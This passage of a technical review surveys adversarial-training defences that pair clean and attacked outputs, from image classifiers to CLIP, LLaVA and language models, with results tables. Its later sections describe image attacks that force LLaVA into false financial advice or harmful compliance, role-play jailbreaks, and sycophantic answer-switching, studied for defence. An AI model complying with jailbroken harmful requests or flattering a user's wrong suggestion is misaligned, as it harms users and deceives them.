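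The loss in *D2R* is

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(g(x), y\big) + \big\| g(x) - f(x') \big\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(g(x) \,\|\, f(x')\big) + \beta\,\Big|\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x) \,\|\, g(x)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(g(x) \,\|\, f(x)\big)\Big| ,$$

where the KL terms compare the softmax probabilities of the two networks. A further change concerns the training attack, which maximises the divergence between the defended network's attacked output and the guide's clean one. The table follows these changes on CIFAR-10, with a WRN-34-10 as the defended network and a ResNet-18 as the guide.

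| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| LBGAT | 88.22% | 52.23% |
| $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$ | 88.35% | 52.80% |
| $\alpha = 30$, $\beta = 1$ | 85.87% | 53.87% |
| $\alpha = 30$, $\beta = 20$ | 86.00% | 54.04% |
| $\alpha = 30$, $\beta = 20$, new attack | 85.68% | 54.65% |

On CIFAR-10, the whole method adds 2.4 points of robust accuracy (the accompanying text gives 1.81) and loses 2.5 points of clean accuracy. Raising the KL weight from 0 to 30 accounts for almost all of that loss and for 1.1 points of the gain. The KL term therefore mostly trades clean accuracy for robustness here, as a larger pairing weight does in TRADES. The Tiny ImageNet results are better evidence for the method. It beat LBGAT by 1.2 points under AutoAttack and 0.4 on clean images, with the same networks, settings and number of epochs.

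The $\beta$ term contributes little. In the table, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 20 changed both accuracies by less than 0.2 points. This may be because the term doesn't measure whether the networks agree. If the guide predicts $(0.9, 0.1)$ and the defended network predicts $(0.1, 0.9)$, both KL divergences are 1.76 and their difference is zero, although the networks predict opposite classes.

### Stopping the gradient on one side

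Waseda and colleagues attribute LBGAT's high clean accuracy to its second network, which keeps the clean and attacked branches apart, and say the guide's quality has little to do with it. They argue that one network can also keep the branches apart, with less memory.

They start with a two-sided penalty on the distance between a network's internal features for the clean and attacked images, added to label losses on both. They found that the penalty and the label losses often push the parameters in opposing directions, which they call gradient conflict. Two losses conflict when the inner product of their gradients is negative, and this happened for over 40% of the parameters during training with the two-sided penalty.

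ALP's downward pull on correct clean predictions is a conflict of this kind. In an example with clean logits $(5, 2, 1)$, attacked logits $(3, 4, 1)$ and the first class correct, minimising either the squared distance or the cross-entropy raises the first attacked logit. The gradients of the two losses with respect to the attacked logits have an inner product of 5.8. With respect to the clean logits, where minimising the squared distance lowers the first logit and minimising the cross-entropy raises it, the inner product is $-0.44$.

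The remedy is to keep the pull on the attacked side and drop the other. With $u$ and $u'$ for the clean and attacked features, and $D$ for the cosine distance between them, the loss becomes

$$a\,\mathrm{CE}\big(z(x'), y\big) + b\,\mathrm{CE}\big(z(x), y\big) + \gamma\, D\big(u', \mathrm{sg}[u]\big),$$

where $a$, $b$ and $\gamma$ are weights and $\mathrm{sg}[\cdot]$ again marks a quantity that the update treats as constant. VAT had already fixed the clean prediction in this way. When Waseda and colleagues trained with only the opposite pull, of clean features towards attacked ones, the conflict became severe.

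The second fault is in the batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature by its mean and variance over the current batch and store running averages of both for use after training. Clean and attacked images produce different feature statistics, so if they share these layers, the stored averages describe a mixture that matches neither. The solution is to train two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and share all other parameters. After training, the network uses the set for attacked images on every input, so there is no need to detect which images are clean.

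The following results separate the two changes. Each cell gives clean and then robust accuracy.

| Penalty and normalisation | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided, shared | 82.93% / 46.50% | 86.25% / 41.17% | 60.23% / 19.66% | 61.70% / 20.72% |
| One-sided, shared | 82.47% / 45.21% | 86.60% / 42.04% | 61.55% / 20.15% | 61.82% / 19.76% |
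| Two-sided, separate | 84.35% / 47.96% | 87.13% / 47.31% | 62.41% / 22.45% | 62.72% / 24.32% |
| One-sided, separate | 85.51% / 49.30% | 88.27% / 47.98% | 67.04% / 22.25% | 67.87% / 24.46% |

Separate normalisation improves clean and robust accuracy in all four settings, raising robust accuracy by 1.5 to 6.1 points. Stopping the gradient helps robustness much less. With shared normalisation it lowers robust accuracy in two settings, and with separate normalisation it adds at most 1.3 points. It mainly helps clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, which it raises by about five points when normalisation is separate.

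These figures weaken the case that gradient conflict is the main cause of poor robustness. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the one-sided penalty with shared normalisation had the best-aligned gradients of the four versions but the lowest accuracy on both measures. Waseda and colleagues explain that making the penalty one-sided also weakens it, which lets clean and attacked features drift further apart and makes the shared normalisation statistics worse.

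In a trained ResNet-18, replacing the normalisation layers for attacked images with those for clean images raised clean accuracy from 87.93% to 92.84% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 52.13% to 1.98%. All other parameters stayed the same.

The complete method, AR-AT, also passes the attacked features through a small extra network before comparing them, penalises several layers and adjusts the label weights automatically. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it averaged 87.82% clean and 49.02% robust accuracy over five runs, compared with LBGAT's averages of 85.00% and 48.85%. With WRN-34-10, it reached 90.89% and 50.77%, which is 2.7 points higher than LBGAT on clean accuracy and 1.8 points lower on robust accuracy.

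Waseda and colleagues rank the methods by the sum of clean and robust accuracy, which puts AR-AT ahead here. A user who cares mainly about attacks would choose LBGAT. Averaging the parameters over training raised AR-AT's robust accuracy with WRN-34-10 to 54.03%, but the competing methods were evaluated without this averaging.

AR-AT compares features, not logits, so its results don't directly show how the one-sided change would affect ALP. Waseda and colleagues do report that TRADES has the same two faults and that an asymmetric version of it is more accurate and more robust. The remedy also depends on batch normalisation, which many transformer networks lack.

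### Other altered images as partners

Two further defences change which versions of an image the pairing term compares. *RegMix* (Liu and Ojha, 2025) builds on FGSM-PGK, a fast form of adversarial training that penalises the squared distance between the outputs at the start and end of the attack. It replaces this distance with KL divergences in both directions, weighted 50 and 20 on CIFAR-10. An optional third KL term ties the final attacked output to the clean one.

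With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two-way version raised robust accuracy from 49.51% to 49.73% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Adding the clean output raised robust accuracy to 49.86% but lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Gains this small could be due to chance. The PGD results, where accuracy rose by 1.4 points, give more support to the abstract's claim of significantly better robustness. Liu and Ojha also claim better defence against larger changes, but when tested on a WRN-34-10 under AutoAttack at 16/255, both versions were slightly less accurate than FGSM-PGK.

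A more convincing benefit of RegMix is stability. By the end of training, the robust accuracy of the WRN-34-10 trained with FGSM-PGK had fallen from 52.36% to 40.25%, while accuracy with the full version of RegMix stayed at 53.04%.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, pair the attacked output with that of an "inverse" example, a copy of the image altered to make the network more confident in the correct class. Earlier work had used inverse examples so that the attacked output would have a better target than a misclassified clean image. Luo and colleagues found that the extra confidence often comes from the background, and they subtract part of the background's contribution before pairing:

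$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\big(\check z - w\,\check z_B\big) \,\Big\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde z)\Big)$$

Here $\check z$ is the logit vector for the inverse example, $\check z_B$ is the logit vector for its background alone, and $w$ is a number between 0 and 1 that a separate estimator sets for each image. Their previous method, DHAT, always used $w = 1$. With WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the new method, HICAT, raised clean accuracy from 83.95% to 85.92% and robust accuracy from 53.10% to 54.56%. HICAT also gained 1.2 points on both measures on ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255.

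The estimator probably does not measure what Luo and colleagues intend. It learns from a classifier's confidence in the correct class on the full image and on a copy in which noise covers the object. If covering the object lowers the confidence, the method counts the background as helpful or neutral. But confidence should drop for any classifier that uses the object, even if the background is misleading.

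In the component tests on ResNet-18, setting $w$ with the estimator instead of fixing it at one half raised robust accuracy from 49.18% to 49.81%. But adding the estimator without either of the losses that use it also raised robust accuracy, from 48.21% to 48.70%. The estimator can't affect training in that case, so differences of about half a point may just be variation between runs.

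## Pairing embeddings in vision-language and language models

ALP compares logits, which exist only for a fixed list of classes, and many newer models have no such list. A captioning model can produce any sentence, and its image encoder outputs a feature vector, called an embedding, instead of class scores. Kannan and colleagues suggested at the end of the ALP paper that pairing intermediate features might also work, and these models are a natural place to try it.

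### Classes written as text

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million captioned images so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. To classify an image, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a cat", and picks the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because the user can change the classes without retraining. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two models that describe images and answer questions about them, pass the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model.

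The first defence for this encoder was TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues published in 2023. It is ordinary adversarial training that uses an image's cosine similarities to captions for the ImageNet classes as logits, and it has no pairing term. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identify two problems with it. TeCoA's loss depends only on the captions used in training, so the encoder may change in ways that harm other classes. The loss also ignores embedding length, which LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use.

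Suppose the captions for "cat" and "dog" have the embeddings $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, and an image has the embedding $(4, 3, 12)$. Changing the image's embedding to $(4, 3, -12)$ leaves its cosine similarity to both captions unchanged, but its similarity to a third caption at $(0, 0, 1)$ falls from 0.92 to $-0.92$. Doubling the original embedding to $(8, 6, 24)$ changes none of the three similarities, but a language model trained on the original embeddings would receive an unfamiliar input. Neither change affects a loss on the cat and dog similarities, whereas a loss on the squared distance from the original embedding would be 576 for the first change and 169 for the second.

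### FARE and its frozen partner

Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, FARE, uses that distance. With $\phi$ for the encoder under training and $\phi_{\text{org}}$ for the original CLIP encoder, the loss for an image $x$ is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| \phi(x') - \phi_{\text{org}}(x) \big\|_2^2 .$$

PGD searches for the permitted change to the image that moves the new encoder's output furthest from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, and training then reduces that distance. FARE uses no labels or captions, and its loss consists only of the pairing term.

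ALP needs its classification loss to stop the network from giving every image the same logits. FARE avoids this collapse by taking its targets from the frozen original encoder. Suppose two images have the original embeddings $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$. If training could move both sides of each pair, mapping every image to $(1, 1)$ would give a loss of zero. With frozen targets, the best constant output is $(1.5, 1.5)$, which still has a loss of 4.5 on each image, so an encoder can reach zero only by reproducing the differences between images.

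The frozen partner also protects clean performance. The unaltered image is one of the permitted inputs, so the distance between the new and old clean embeddings can never exceed the maximum in the loss. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small distance between them also keeps the similarity to any caption nearly unchanged:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x), \psi(t))\big| \le \frac{2\,\|\phi(x) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}{\max\big(\|\phi(x)\|_2, \|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2\big)},$$

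where $\psi(t)$ is the caption's embedding. Unlike TeCoA's loss, this bound covers captions that nobody had in mind during training.

*Sim-CLIP* (2024) tries to prevent collapse without a frozen encoder. It compares the current encoder's outputs for the clean and attacked images, treating each output as constant in turn, and averages the two losses. As written, this formula can't help, because one loss supplies the gradient for the attacked output, the other supplies it for the clean output, and their average has half the gradient of the plain two-sided loss. Unless a further layer breaks the symmetry, any protection must come from something else, such as the pretrained starting point.

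FARE uses the same squared distance as ALP, but its attack maximises the pairing term, as in TRADES. It most closely resembles the image classification methods that use guide models, such as LBGAT, although those guide models continue to learn. FARE does what the ALP paper suggested, but Schlarmann and colleagues do not cite that paper. They also tested the sum of absolute differences, which Kannan and colleagues had thought might work for logits, and found almost no difference from squared distance.

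### Results for classification and for LLaVA

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet for two epochs with ten-step PGD, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP originally. They trained TeCoA the same way, which made it much better than the originally released version. In a test with a smaller encoder and a perturbation limit of 1/255, its ImageNet accuracy under attack rose from 35.8% to 53.2%, so TeCoA was not a weak baseline.

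In the next table, "other datasets" is the average over 13 classification datasets not used in fine-tuning. The LLaVA score averages two captioning scores and two question-answering accuracies. The captioning scores use CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100. The attacks have a limit of 4/255.

| Encoder (training limit) | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, attacked | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, attacked |
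|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 27.0% | 61.6 | 19.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 20.5% | 71.1 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% | 55.2 | 24.0 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% | 65.0 | 26.3 |

FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is its clean performance on datasets other than ImageNet, where it scores about seven points higher on classification and nearly ten points higher with LLaVA. This is consistent with FARE's embeddings staying closer to the original ones. With training at 4/255, the average squared distance from the original clean embedding was 48 for FARE and 293 for TeCoA on clean images, and 82 for FARE and 335 for TeCoA under attack. For the original encoder under attack, it was 904.

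The evidence that FARE is more robust than TeCoA is weaker. TeCoA is clearly ahead on ImageNet, as expected, since it trains on the labels. On the other datasets, FARE's half-point lead at 4/255 comes from a single dataset, PCAM. PCAM has two classes, and both encoders have 50.0% clean accuracy on it, which is no better than guessing. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA. On LLaVA, FARE's lead under attack comes mostly from captioning, and TeCoA is slightly ahead on one of the two question-answering sets.

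Other researchers rank FARE lower. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that its method has 23.84% higher robust accuracy than FARE and 3.41% lower clean accuracy. However, *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that the method was trained on Tiny ImageNet in its original experiments and does less well when trained on ImageNet.

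### How hard the attacks tried

Short attacks overstated robustness here, as they had for ALP. Schlarmann and colleagues compared an existing attack on captioning with their own, which runs several 100-step attacks against different reference captions and uses more computation on the images that withstand them. For OpenFlamingo with the FARE encoder and a perturbation limit of 4/255, the captioning score was 55.6 under the older attack and 21.7 under the new one, which took about an eighth of the time.

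Another attack used 10,000 steps to try to force LLaVA to output an exact sentence, such as false financial advice. It succeeded every time with the original encoder and in none of 150 attempts with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. At 2/255, an attack of 500 steps would have succeeded only 59.3% of the time even against the undefended model.

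A third test used altered images to try to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With pixel changes limited to 16/255, the attack raised harmful answers from 12 to 24 out of 40 with the original encoder, but only from 13 to 15 with FARE. TeCoA did about as well as FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness. Their classification tests used only the two PGD-type attacks from AutoAttack and no gradient-free attack, so gradient masking could have gone undetected.

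### Successors that give up the original embedding

Several later methods pair the encoder being fine-tuned with CLIP's original encoder. According to *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), FARE matches features, PMG-AFT matches predictions, and AdvFLYP matches both. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead combines a TeCoA-type encoder and a FARE-type encoder by aligning their embeddings. Recent gains from fine-tuning the encoder alone have been small. In LLaVA at 8/255, the encoder from *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) beat FARE by 1.8 points on captioning and 1.4 on question answering.

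The largest improvements came from training without a pairing term. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model this way, using web-scale data and adversarial images from the start. The attack tries to make images match the wrong captions, and the model learns to match them to the right ones. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that none of the three models trained on, with an attack limit of 4/255.

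| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | ObjectNet, clean | ObjectNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA (4/255) | 74.9% | 42.5% | 39.6% | 13.1% |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.8% | 35.4% | 43.9% | 9.7% |
| Adversarial pre-training | 74.8% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 42.9% |

Wang and colleagues' model is also larger, takes higher-resolution images and saw far more data during adversarial training, so its 24.6-point lead over FARE on ImageNet doesn't measure the effect of pairing. The lead does show how much more robust a model can be than one given a short fine-tuning run on ImageNet.

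Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that forcing an encoder to stay close to CLIP's original embeddings limits how robust it can become. They took encoders that had undergone large-scale adversarial pre-training, connected them to LLaVA, and retrained the rest of the system to use the new embeddings. Under strong attacks, this beat FARE-like plug-in encoders by an average of 28 points on captioning and 11.7 on question answering. Adversarial training of the whole system added another 1.9 and 4.3 points, respectively.

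Their argument is plausible, since the original encoder was not trained to use features that survive an attack. But their comparison changes the encoder, its training data and the training of LLaVA at once. Training the same encoder on the same data with and without the distance to CLIP would test the argument directly. The constraint also lets a FARE encoder replace the original in an existing system without retraining, which their approach does not allow.

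Both teams found that adversarial training of LLaVA fails with the ordinary CLIP encoder. Malik and colleagues saw both clean and robust performance fall, and Wang and colleagues describe the resulting model as "completely crashed".

### Consistency training for language models

Language models have a similar problem with text. A model may answer a question correctly but switch to a wrong answer when the user says they prefer it, which researchers call sycophancy. It may also refuse a harmful request but comply when a jailbreak puts the same request inside a role-play or other misleading text. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to respond to the prompt with the added text (the wrapped prompt, $x_w$) as it does to the plain prompt, $x_c$.

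They compare two methods. The first matches outputs and comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues. The original model, with parameters $\theta_0$, answers the plain prompt, and training makes the current model more likely to give the same answer $y$ to the wrapped prompt. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the loss as $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_w)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's distribution over answers. If $y$ is a random draw from the original model's distribution, the average loss is

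$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_c) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_w)\big) + H\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_c)\big).$$

The entropy term $H$ is constant because the original model is frozen. Output matching is therefore KL pairing with a frozen clean partner, with the loss estimated from sampled answers.

The second method, which Irpan and colleagues introduce, matches the model's internal activations. Its loss is the squared distance between the current model's activations on the wrapped prompt and the original model's on the plain prompt, averaged over layers and word positions. This is close to FARE's loss, but while an image and its attacked copy have the same size, a wrapped prompt is longer than the plain one, so many of its positions have no counterpart. Irpan and colleagues therefore compare only the text that both prompts share at the end.

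Before training anything, they copied the plain prompt's activations into the model as it processed the wrapped prompt, to test whether matching activations could help. On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, this raised the share of answers that did not follow the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Copying at only one layer gave 65%.

Irpan and colleagues cite earlier work on consistency regularisation, which trains models to give the same output for an example and an altered copy of it. They do not cite ALP, so consistency training is similar to ALP but not derived from it.

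### Results for outputs and activations

The table shows three of the five models they trained. The sycophancy and jailbreak columns come from separate training runs. The harmful requests are from the ClearHarm test set, with jailbreaks added. The benign requests are from WildJailbreak and look harmful but are not.

| Model | Training | Resisted wrong suggestion | Answered harmful request | Answered benign request |
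|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 48.9% | 54.4% | 95.2% |
| | Activations | 64.0% | 16.9% | 93.3% |
| | Outputs | 61.7% | 2.1% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 67.8% | 76.4% | 97.1% |
| | Activations | 80.1% | 56.3% | 100.0% |
| | Outputs | 79.5% | 11.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 86.0% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| | Activations | 86.7% | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| | Outputs | 89.2% | 2.9% | 73.1% |

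The two methods do about equally well on sycophancy, but matching outputs stops far more jailbreaks. It also makes Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse about a quarter of the benign requests, a drawback comparable to the clean accuracy that image classifiers lose. Irpan and colleagues chose each model by a score that balances safety against helpfulness, and report that other settings gave smaller safety gains with fewer unnecessary refusals.

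Training Gemma 3 4B to match outputs increased the distance between activations, and training it to match activations barely reduced the output loss. Pairing features and pairing outputs can therefore lead to different solutions, at least in this model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, using both losses gave about the same results as matching outputs alone.

It's less clear how much it matters whether the paired answers come from the model itself. For sycophancy, training Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, reduced its accuracy on a general knowledge test from 90.3% to 66.4%, while training on its own answers reduced it only to 89.1%. For jailbreaks, refusals from an older model sometimes worked better. Training on them reduced Gemma 3 4B's rate of harmful answers to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% when it trained on its own refusals, though it also answered fewer benign requests.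 The desired answer to a harmful request is nearly always a refusal, so an older model's refusal can serve much like a class label.

### Unsafe partners and untested attacks

As in TRADES, the pairing loss preserves the model's answer to the clean input, whether or not that answer is right. Irpan and colleagues warn that this could make a model consistently unsafe, and they kept only the harmful requests that the original model had refused in plain form. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites a 2026 finding that consistency training can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

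Added text also raises a problem that small image changes don't, because the text may be relevant and a user's suggestion may be correct. A change of 4/255 to a photograph carries no information about its content, so a model can in principle ignore it without losing anything. Training a model to ignore suggestions doesn't teach it which ones deserve attention (*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, 2026).

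Irpan and colleagues use a prepared set of wrappers instead of searching for the worst added text during training, which is the biggest difference from ALP. This makes their method more like stability training with random noise than like ALP or FARE. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to other internal quantities and four more kinds of misleading context.

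The jailbreak tests include wrappers that the model did not see in training, so they measure some generalisation. But Irpan and colleagues did not optimise new attacks against the trained models. The 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash is therefore the success rate of existing jailbreaks, and an attacker who adapts to the defence may do considerably better, as PGD did against stability training.
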